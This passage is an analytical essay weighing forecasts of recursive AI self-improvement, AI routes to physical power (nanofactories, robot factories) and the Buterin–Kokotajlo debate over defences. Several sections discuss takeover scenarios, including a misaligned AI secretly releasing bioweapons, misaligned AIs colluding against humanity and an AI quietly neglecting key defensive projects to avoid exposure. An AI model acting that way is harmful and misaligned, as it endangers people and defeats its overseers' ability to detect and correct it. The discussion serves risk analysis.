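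Narayanan and Kapoor predict that automation will increase gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees and says its model has no jumps either. It compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

### What remains when most of the work is fast

The effect of a gradual increase depends largely on the work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

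1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If AI speeds up only part of a project, the remaining part limits how much faster the whole project can get, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. In a ten-week project, researchers might spend eight weeks on coding and analysis, and two weeks deciding what to try and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did them instantly, the project would still take two weeks, so it can never be more than five times faster.

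| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A tenfold improvement in AI makes little difference if AI can help with only half the work, but a great deal if it can help with 99%. Sceptics and forecasters can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about whether s, the share of the work AI can help with, will approach 1.

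Anthropic has already run into the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint there once Claude was writing so much of the code. Handing the review to Claude as well would raise s but also remove one of the points where a person might notice that something had gone wrong.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but they may not. If coding takes almost no time, a team could run many small experiments where it used to run a few large ones, and gain more than the formula allows. It could also gain less, if it fills the saved time with experiments that weren't worth running before.

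Computing power could become the main constraint even if AI did all the work of human researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly feed into a public product. They also expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce spurts of growth that run out. For example, if software already runs at 50% of the maximum efficiency of its chips, AI can at most double its speed.

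AI may also be good mainly at finding easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that several prominent researchers say such agents have collected only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took them roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work. It then let six AI models start from an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. METR estimated that people would have achieved an improvement of about 4% for the same money, but called this estimate very uncertain. The models also worked alone, so the test doesn't measure how much they help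 a researcher who chooses the ideas and leaves the coding to them.

### A joint forecast and its results so far

Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025 with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. It grew out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

The signatories accept the reasoning behind the bottleneck formula. As long as AI automates only parts of AI research, they expect something else to hold the work up, so that progress speeds up but not dramatically. They think strong AGI would change this, because they picture it as "humans in the cloud" that can learn new tasks and coordinate with one another. It could therefore take over whatever work was left, which makes s equal to 1 by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the world would not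 be normal if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, but they still doubt that anybody will.

The statement makes several forecasts specific enough to check. All five signatories thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps even on the ARC-AGI series of unfamiliar puzzles. Progress has been at least that fast. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5% on a test where people can solve every puzzle. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that the model scored 62.7% under the conditions the foundation uses to compare companies, and 99.9% when it could also use memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

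The signatories disagreed about how much such scores mean, and flaws since found in one of the benchmarks give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. In February 2026, OpenAI audited problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI found that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training and that at least 59% of the problems it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. The benchmark may therefore have understated models' abilities as well as overstated them.

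The signatories also said that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. It is too early to know, but Narayanan's keynote described his team's tests of models released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose dramatically, but measures of reliability, such as whether an agent succeeds every time at a task it can do, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

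Their forecast that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029 looks more doubtful. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. A month later, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

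Both claims need independent checking. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, and Mowshowitz mentions the proof only in passing. Alpoge's part in the proof also matters, because the forecast was about discoveries that AI makes independently. If even a fraction of the results hold up, though, the forecast, which people on both sides had signed, was too cautious about mathematics by more than two years. On Narayanan's account, mathematics is the best case for AI because a computer can check a proof. But he had also said that AI was nowhere near the great creative leaps of science, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be hard to reconcile with that. Whether AI can make discoveries that depend on slow experiments remains open.

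### How fast AI research is speeding up

Most figures on the automation of AI research come from companies that sell AI. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. *RSI Is the New AGI* adds that this share was less than 5% before the first version of Claude Code, and that code output per person had risen eightfold. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. These numbers show that researchers use AI heavily, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes, because a team can write eight times as much code without having eight times as many good ideas.

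Anthropic has tried to measure this more directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models did not yet speed up research enough to make two years of progress in one, which is a threshold for stricter security and monitoring under its safety policy.

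Anthropic also invited METR to examine that claim and gave it 11 weeks inside the company. METR's report, published in November, is less reassuring. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. It plotted the test scores of every model Anthropic had built, including three unreleased ones, and found that the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. It ruled out extra computing power as the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought they could not explain why it had lasted.

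This is the best evidence available, and outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. The doubling applies to easily measured tasks at one company, and the bottom of the range is a fairly modest 1.3. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump in spring 2026 and no lasting change of pace. The joint statement had warned that a secret burst of rapid improvement would be dangerous, and the clearest signs of acceleration were in models the public had not seen.

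Although METR is part of the AI-safety community, it is unlikely to have found a substantial acceleration just because it feared one. Mowshowitz says its team had not expected that result, and Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, the journalist Leighton Woodhouse concluded that Anthropic had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. He seems to confuse that definition with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic's June paper defined the term as full automation of the process, while the policy's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress.

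A doubling also doesn't mean that progress can now sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and eight colleagues, most of them academic economists, estimate that AI researchers have made algorithms about three times as efficient every year, but have had to triple their research effort each year to do it. A tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. For AI to sustain this pace without more people or chips, those 7 points must make research roughly three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. From engineers' reports of their own productivity, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point, though it seems to be rising.

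The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. The paper also cites a study in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and AI progress would already be above it. But OpenAI says the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold, the threshold is higher than 15%. METR, in its note on the paper, calls the calibration "very loose", which seems fair.

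Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9% against a threshold of 15%, each gain in ability leads to a further gain about 0.6 times as large, then another 0.36 times as large as the original, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. If the feedback stayed at that strength, progress would settle at about 2.5 times its pace without AI's help and would not keep accelerating. METR's result is consistent with this. If progress has settled at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI's help supplies 0.8 of every 2 units of progress, which puts the feedback at 40% of the threshold. If the pace is still rising, the feedback must be stronger than that.

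*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why the speed of progress alone can't show whether AI that improves AI escapes those limits. It describes a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is still below 1.

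In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical than Cunningham and colleagues. He estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his estimate is comparable with theirs, AI's help could have made progress at most about 1.25 times as fast as it would have been without it, which is hard to reconcile with METR's central finding two months later. Naam had said that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so.

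At the other extreme, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years. Basil Halperin co-wrote both this paper and Cunningham's, so rival schools of economics explain little of the difference between them. The simulation assumes that AI has fully automated software research, and whether this will happen is the main point in dispute.

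Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader abilities that matter to the economy, and show that the first could accelerate without the second. They add that politics and regulation could substantially slow deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about what happens in hospitals, at least for a while, even if they are wrong about what happens inside AI companies.

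The *AI 2027* forecasters had meanwhile pushed back their dates for strong AGI. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland and Larsen's was 2031. By their joint statement that November, Kokotajlo had moved to 2030, Lifland to 2035 and Larsen to 2033, because of events since publication and improvements to their model. If METR has dated the acceleration correctly, Anthropic's progress had begun to speed up about a month before that statement. Mowshowitz now puts the speed-up of AI research several months ahead of the original scenario.

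## From intelligence to power over the physical world

Faster AI research would give a company more capable software. Software can act directly on other computers, but it needs workers or machines to pour concrete, run a chemistry experiment or guard a building. The fourth step of the argument, in which superintelligent AI gains power in the physical world, depends on how the AI would get those workers or machines.

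Narayanan and Kapoor think that talk of superintelligence obscures this problem. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes and disputes, they argue that intelligence is hard to define or to measure on one scale, and that what matters for AI's impact is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. The forecasters answer with a half-serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a person. People could argue about whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a human, but nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is. This is a good reply to the complaint about measurement, but it doesn't address the point about power, because a prisoner can be far cleverer than his jailers and still be unable to leave his cell.

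### The nanotechnology scenario

Yudkowsky's best-known account of how an AI might gain power over the physical world is in his 2022 post *AGI Ruin*. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI with a reasonable connection to the outside world could soon do without human infrastructure. As an illustration, he imagines that it has microscopic machines built, which copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. He calls this a lower bound on how well a real superintelligence would do.

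In the argument, the machines are both a weapon and a replacement for the human economy. An AI that killed everyone without having such machines would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips.

Yudkowsky called the machines "diamondoid bacteria". In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal looked into the science behind the phrase. He could find no academic paper that contained it, and no use of it before a tweet by Yudkowsky in September 2021. Chemists have used "diamondoid" since the 1960s for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, while enthusiasts for molecular machines use it for almost any very stiff material. titotal thought it was unwise to coin the phrase, because readers who took it for a scientific term, searched for it and found nothing would assume that Yudkowsky was making things up. At least one prominent critic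 of effective altruism had already cited the phrase as a reason to dismiss AI risk.

But there was real research behind it. Eric Drexler proposed in his 1991 thesis that machines could assemble products molecule by molecule, much as factories assemble cars. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a project to build such a machine. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a device, possibly small enough for a desktop, that would turn simple feedstocks such as natural gas into large products with every atom in its intended place. The group hoped first to place single atoms by mechanical force, then to assemble complex structures, then to assemble enormous numbers of them at once, and finally to build a nanofactory that could build another. It expected to complete the first three stages by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

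It never completed the first. As far as titotal could tell, every publication the group listed was theoretical or computational. One representative paper simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool can't grip a single atom by friction, so it has to bond to the atom and then break the bond, which titotal compares to laying bricks with a hand glued to each brick. In the simulation, one version of the tool pulled the atoms back up four times out of five, and another did so every time. A later paper reported that the better version worked reliably, which titotal found hard to believe.

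Only one experimental team took part. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had written a detailed critique of the idea in 2004 but joined the project anyway. His team began in 2008 and after ten months had only a few blurred images of the diamond surface. Without sharp images, researchers can't tell whether they have put an atom in the right place. The team switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and mechanically flipped an atomic-scale switch. titotal found hardly any work on the diamond version after 2013.

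This history only partly supports the charge of insularity. Theorists spent years designing tools for a surface that experimenters could barely see, and more contact with laboratories might have shown them the problem earlier. But the project recruited one of its sharpest critics, and titotal regards it as honest research that failed, as most ambitious research does. The forecasts look worse than the research. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

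By 2023 other kinds of nanotechnology had made more progress. Researchers had folded DNA into tiny boxes and flasks, and one team had used a DNA device against tumours in mice. But Moriarty told titotal that in the 33 years since IBM researchers used a probe to spell the company's name in xenon atoms, nobody had used one to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. "Marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon," he wrote. titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all.

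A separate essay, *grey goo is unlikely*, questions whether self-replicating machines could have their claimed advantages over living cells. For example, a machine made largely of a rare material would struggle to find enough of it outside a controlled environment. Living things already have this problem, since a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

### A million superintelligences

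Kokotajlo replied to titotal on the day the review appeared. He accepted that ordinary human science would probably not produce nanofactories in our lifetimes, but wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He put the chance that a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory is physically possible at about 80%, and the chance that one made of any material is possible at 95%. He guessed a 50% chance of seeing something like a very powerful nanofactory, but only a 5% chance that it would be made of diamondoid. titotal put the chance that the diamondoid version is possible even in principle at 10% at most. He agreed that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria was very likely possible, but had no idea how much more impressive.

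Nobody knows how much more insight, computing and experiment the job requires, so Kokotajlo arrives at his 50% by spreading his uncertainty over many powers of ten and estimating how many of them AI could cover. Suppose the job needs at least as much effort as people have made so far and at most ten billion times as much, with each power of ten equally likely. If AI can supply 100,000 times as much effort, it has a 50% chance of success. If experiments are the scarce input and AI can run only 100 times as many, the chance drops to 20%. The method is reasonable, but the answer depends almost entirely on the starting range and on which input runs short. Kokotajlo admitted that his number was a wild guess and thought titotal's were too.

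titotal expected experiments to run short. An AI that relies on people in a laboratory has to work at their pace, and an AI that wants to replace them needs an automated laboratory, which people would have to build first. He thought either would take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought the AIs could direct people's hands and work faster than any human team, and could have an automated laboratory within about two years. He was assuming a million superintelligences "with an obedient human nation of servants". titotal asked why nobody in this nation would warn the rest of the world, and why AIs that could control people so completely would need nanotechnology.

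This seems to be the most damaging point in the exchange. If the AIs already command a nation, they have gained great physical power before they build any molecular machine, and the scenario doesn't explain how. Kokotajlo put off answering the question about warnings to stay on the main thread. He also thought a million superintelligences would probably exist by 2030, because whoever has the computers to train one can run many copies. His later forecasts for strong AGI imply that this was somewhat early.

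Kokotajlo also argued that the failure of one proposed method is very little evidence against the general claim. In his view, Yudkowsky was an amateur guessing how a superintelligence might build something. People in the nineteenth century could have predicted heavier-than-air flight even though their sketches of flying machines would have been wrong.

The failure matters less if an AI has many other routes to physical power. If it has ten independent routes and each has a 20% chance of working, at least one works 89% of the time, and ruling one out lowers this only to 87%. With three such routes, ruling one out lowers the chance from 49% to 36%. The routes aren't fully independent, though. Yudkowsky presumably chose nanotechnology because he thought it an especially clear case, and if slow experiments are a problem for the clearest case, they may be a problem for the others too. The failure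 should therefore lower a reader's confidence somewhat, but not nearly as much as if the whole argument rested on diamond. One reader of the review, who had studied materials science, asked for similar technical assessments of other scenarios, without which the claim that there are many other routes is hard to test. Kokotajlo said he wanted them too.

Yudkowsky commented in November 2023 that he had mostly switched to the term "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that there was no known way to build diamond structures. The new term covers more possible machines, but another commenter pointed out that much of diamond's supposed advantage is its stiffness, which would let machines place atoms precisely and predictably. Softer machines would work more like living cells, where each step succeeds only some of the time and damaged parts need constant repair. Dropping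 diamond therefore makes the machines more plausible but may weaken the case that they would far outclass bacteria.

### The robot economy

*AI 2027* describes a slower route to physical power, through factories. In the scenario, superintelligent AI directs the mass production of robots with the approval of a government that wants them. *AI 2027* compares the pace with the conversion of factories in wartime. This route needs no new physics, and it avoids titotal's objection that someone would raise the alarm, because the build-up is public.

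American car factories made tanks and aircraft during the Second World War, which is good evidence that industry can change what it makes within a few years when a government insists. But those factories already had skilled workers, machine tools and suppliers, and engineers knew how to design a tank. Robots that can do most physical work would need designs that don't yet exist and large supplies of motors, sensors and hands. The wartime comparison also depends on something like wartime politics, in which the state is a guaranteed buyer and the public accepts disruption. Without those conditions, it shows only how fast production could grow.

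The time needed to scale up robot production depends heavily on the growth rate. In a hypothetical case, production has to double ten times to go from 1,000 robots a month to a million. That takes ten months if production doubles every month, five years if it doubles every six months, and ten years if it doubles every year. Robots that help to build robot factories could shorten the doubling time, but only if the remaining work doesn't delay them.

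Suppose a new factory takes two years, including six months spent on permits and waiting for deliveries. If AI and robots do everything else ten times faster, the factory takes just under eight months, and permits and deliveries account for more than three quarters of that. The AI Futures Project doesn't think industrial barriers like these are insurmountable, because AI would provide "intellectual and bureaucratic assistance" and could persuade officials to cut red tape. In the example, halving the six months of delays would bring the total below five months, while even infinitely fast robots couldn't get it below six if the delays stayed the same. The forecasters are right to include bureaucracy, but their scenario then depends on officials agreeing to cut it.

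Fukuyama and titotal both also argue that people learn to make physical things partly by making flawed versions first. A robot hand that works in simulation may wear out after a month on a production line, and engineers would need about a month of testing to discover this. Thousands of robots could run such tests at the same time, which would help engineers compare many designs, but not when each test depends on the result of the last. Here too, forecasters who expect very rapid growth need to say how much of the work must be done in sequence.

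### Fukuyama on intelligence and growth

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, has no stake in the old arguments about nanotechnology. His *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025) begins with a friend from the technology business who has always admired people he considers "very smart". Fukuyama sees the same admiration throughout Silicon Valley and thinks it leads intelligent people to overestimate what intelligence can do.

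Fukuyama left open whether superintelligence is possible, because he didn't feel able to judge. Even if it is, he doubted that economies would grow by 10, 15 or 20% a year, as some enthusiasts expect. People today have more collective cognitive ability than ever, so he thought something else must be limiting growth. One candidate is materials. He argued that at 10% annual growth China, America and Europe would soon run out of farmland, water, energy and nearly everything else.

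Output that grows 10% a year doubles in a little over seven years. But doubling output doesn't require twice as much material, because economists measure output by what people pay for it. A better drug may contain no more matter than a worse one. The material used per dollar of output can therefore fall, and if it falls fast enough, total material use stays constant.

| Annual growth | Time for output to double | Annual fall in material per unit of output that keeps total use constant |
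|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 2.0% |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 9.1% |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 13.0% |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 16.7% |

Fukuyama's claim is therefore too strong, but the table supports his point about very fast growth. If material use per unit of output falls by 3% a year, then after 30 years total use is about a quarter lower with 2% annual growth, but seven times as high with 10%. Growth that fast would have to come mostly from things that use little material, or AI would have to cut material use per unit of output at a rate that seems hard to sustain. Forecasters have often wrongly predicted that resources would run out, as Landau-Taylor's list of failed apocalypses illustrates, so there is also some reason to doubt the word "soon".

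The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece by an Oxford researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from the make-up of the economy. It reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted American growth of 10–15% a year. The writer replies that manufacturing, law and banking make up only about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise total output by 20%, or about 1.8% a year over ten years. If the rest of the economy did not grow, those sectors would have to grow about ninefold for total output to rise by 10% a year for a decade.

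The calculation is sound, but it assumes that AI does little for sectors such as construction, hospitality and elderly care. Capable robots would change that, at least in construction. The argument is therefore a good objection to predictions of very fast growth from software alone, but it would have little bearing on an economy where robots did much of the physical work.

Fukuyama's best argument is about politics. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested in a talk that AGI would soon be able to bring clean water to struggling cities. Fukuyama answered that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, unionised workers fear for their jobs, business owners don't want their streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and use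 violence against anyone who interferes. He wrote that a superintelligent machine might understand all this but would have "no way of overcoming" it.

That last claim goes too far. A clever negotiator could offer the workers other jobs or find a cheaper route for the pipes, and human politicians sometimes get water systems built. But the example shows that knowing what to do and getting people to do it are separate problems, and that more intelligence may help much less with the second.

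### Building and destroying

The 2025 essay was about growth and did not discuss AI escaping human control. In September 2026, Fukuyama still thought that people overvalue intelligence as a source of growth, but he had become more open to the catastrophic scenarios. These views are compatible because building something, such as a water pipe, usually requires many people to cooperate, while damaging it may require almost nobody.

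Fukuyama's city shows this. If each of the five groups has an independent 70% chance of going along with the new water system, all five will agree only 17% of the time, and the project will otherwise fail. The armed gangs could never build a water system, but they can stop one without the finance minister's consent. An AI that wanted to improve the city would have to deal with all five groups, but it might be able to shut off the water using only a flaw in the software that controls the pumps. Slow politics can therefore delay the benefits of AI for decades without giving much protection against this kind of harm.

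The asymmetry has limits, though. Cutting off one city's water falls far short of killing everyone. An attack meant to leave no survivors has to succeed almost everywhere, against people who respond once they notice it and who may have AI of their own. Lasting control is harder still, because it involves building. To rule, or merely to keep running, an AI would need electricity, spare parts, and people or robots to install them. Most of Fukuyama's obstacles to growth would then be obstacles to takeover as well.

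The scenarios differ in when the AI needs human cooperation. An AI that only does damage needs little at any stage. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI needs a little help at the start and none afterwards, so the scenario depends heavily on machines that can replace the economy. In *AI 2027*, the AI needs a lot of help for years, until robots can do the work. Objections about factories and permits are strongest against *AI 2027*, and objections about chemistry are strongest against Yudkowsky's scenario, but neither kind is strong against the scenario in which an AI only does damage.

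Fukuyama's change of mind is a small piece of independent evidence. He is a political scientist who had publicly criticised Silicon Valley's faith in intelligence, and he kept that criticism after changing his mind. By the formula for correlated opinions, one such person may count for more than dozens who learned the argument from the same blogs. But he is only one person, and he had said he couldn't judge the technical questions. His shift is better evidence that someone can accept the political objections and still take catastrophe seriously than it is of how likely catastrophe is.

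Political constraints also depend on who benefits. Fukuyama's water system harms organised groups and mostly benefits people with little influence. During a rivalry between great powers, the military, large manufacturers and their investors could support a robot programme, and far fewer people might have both a reason and the power to refuse it. If people find an AI useful, the finance minister may have asked for the robots himself, so the AI may not have to overcome his opposition.

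## Whether defences would keep pace with attackers

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks *AI 2027* overlooks the possibility that people facing a hostile AI would have powerful AI of their own. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous economic and destructive power while everybody else's defences barely improve. Yet the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, even in the ending where everyone dies. Buterin thinks a world with such cures could also protect itself far better than today's can.

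He mostly leaves aside when superhuman AI will arrive and whether it will be dangerous by default, though he expects it later than 2027 and says his argument gets stronger the longer it takes. He disputes the last part of the story, in which Consensus-1, the AI that by then controls the world, secretly spreads biological weapons through major cities in 2030, kills most people within hours and sends drones after the rest.

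### Disease, computer security and persuasion

Buterin points to defences against disease that people are already developing. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can reduce the spread of airborne infections. With sensors, people could learn within hours that they were infected, or detect an unfamiliar virus in the environment. He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, quarantining people promptly by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, enough to stop measles, which spreads from each case to about 15 other people if nobody is immune.

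The result depends heavily on how many people have the protection. If each measure reached only half of the situations where infection happens, the three factors would shrink to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, and each case of measles would still infect about five others. Buterin acknowledges that governments are slow to install such measures, but replies that the scenario isn't set in today's world. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit lamps and filters in buildings.

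He still expects a biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous, but he thinks a high chance of an attack partly failing might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He adds three conditions for such defences to work: local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to disable everyone's computer defences at once, and it must not have persuaded people that defending themselves is unnecessary. He thinks the first could go either way, and argues that pessimists give up on the other two too easily.

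Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. He expects that developers will eventually use AI to find the flaws in their software before they release it. His evidence that bug rates are falling is thin, since it comes from a survey that an AI research tool compiled for him, but his argument is reasonable. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and its developer finds and fixes 90. An attacker with the same tool will find nothing, because the tool detects only the 90 flaws that have been fixed. An attacker with a better tool may find some of the other ten, and needs only one. Defenders are therefore better off when everybody has good tools than when attackers have better tools that nobody else can use.

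Buterin adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't produce secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than the forecasters imagine. But in the scenario those copies work for Consensus-1. They would secure its computers, and people would benefit only if it chose to help them.

He proposes a similar defence against persuasion, in which people have an AI on their own devices that acts in their interests and warns them about manipulation, as a Taiwanese app already does for suspicious messages. He would settle for protecting politicians, civil servants and key company staff, because the scenario's decisive events fit within one election cycle. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the essay, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared. Yudkowsky's example shows that a possible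 defence can still come too late, though companies may have more reason to build defences against familiar threats such as scams.

### Who would control the defensive AI

Kokotajlo reposted the essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) and answered it passage by passage. He accepted that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare for any particular kind of attack, but he doubted that such a rival would exist. In his scenario for 2028, the leading AI companies absorb, join or crush their competitors until the AIs of one American and one Chinese company develop nearly all new technology. Both companies' AIs are misaligned, and they develop cures for cancer but not defences against themselves.

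This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the ending then depends on a wave of mergers and failures that, as far as Kokotajlo remembered, the scenario doesn't describe. Competition authorities, investors and rival governments could all interfere with that consolidation.

Kokotajlo also feared that friendly AIs six months behind the leader would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to take longer than that. How much a delay matters depends on the pace of progress, as Buterin had explained to 80,000 Hours in 2024. The ratio between the capabilities of a leader and a follower a fixed time behind stays the same under steady exponential growth, but widens if growth is faster than exponential. If capability doubles every four months, a project six months behind has about 35%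 of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the same project has less than 2%, and one three months behind has 12.5%.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the simulation of explosive growth, replied that six months seemed fine because robots and factories would take years to build. He and Kokotajlo may both be right about different attacks, since six months matters much less for an attack that needs new factories than for one that needs only software.

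Other readers asked whether misaligned AIs could hold back defences without exposing themselves. Davidson suggested that a company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI kept missing good ideas, its developers would have evidence against it. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that mattered, and people would never agree that this proved bad intent. He conceded that this would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI and wanted strong defences. The scenario assumes that the company's leaders trust the AI, so evidence of neglected defences might not alarm them.

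Having several AIs also helps less if all of them are misaligned. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought they might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't betray the others for a reward from people, who can offer legally enforceable contracts. Finnveden liked the idea of such deals but doubted that people would offer enough, or could tell which AI was honest once all of them were far cleverer than the people judging them.

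Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, which had to be short. But he thought surviving the first strike would not be enough. Even if hackers could not disable France's power grid, France would still have to defeat an army of robots built in America and China. This weakens Buterin's argument about deterrence, because an attacker who can win the war anyway loses little if the first strike fails. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario and predicted that he would have trouble explaining who would build the defensive tools in time.

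### Spreading AI or restricting it

Buterin's policy conclusions overlap a good deal with those of the AI-safety community. He wants to slow the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he supports alignment research and transparency rules for AI companies. But he would rather strengthen the defences of potential victims than try to stop every attacker, and he thinks defence is hopeless mainly when one actor gets far ahead. He therefore considers it dangerous to build a single dominant AI and trust that it is aligned, or to treat open models as simply bad, though he doesn't think releasing a model openly justifies advancing frontier capabilities faster.

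Kokotajlo agreed about open models and about the danger of a single dominant AI. He disagreed about relying on protection for potential victims, because societies deal with murder by catching murderers rather than giving everyone body armour. He wants international coordination on AGI and thinks it could work even if attack is generally easier than defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer defence to restriction, but they don't expect superintelligence. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute proposed resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, as the main policy against catastrophic risk. In 2026 they defended it against Derek Thompson, who thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell. Their reply, the Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, acknowledges that an attacker doesn't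 have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore doesn't protect against misuse, and safety depends on whether new capabilities help attackers or defenders more.

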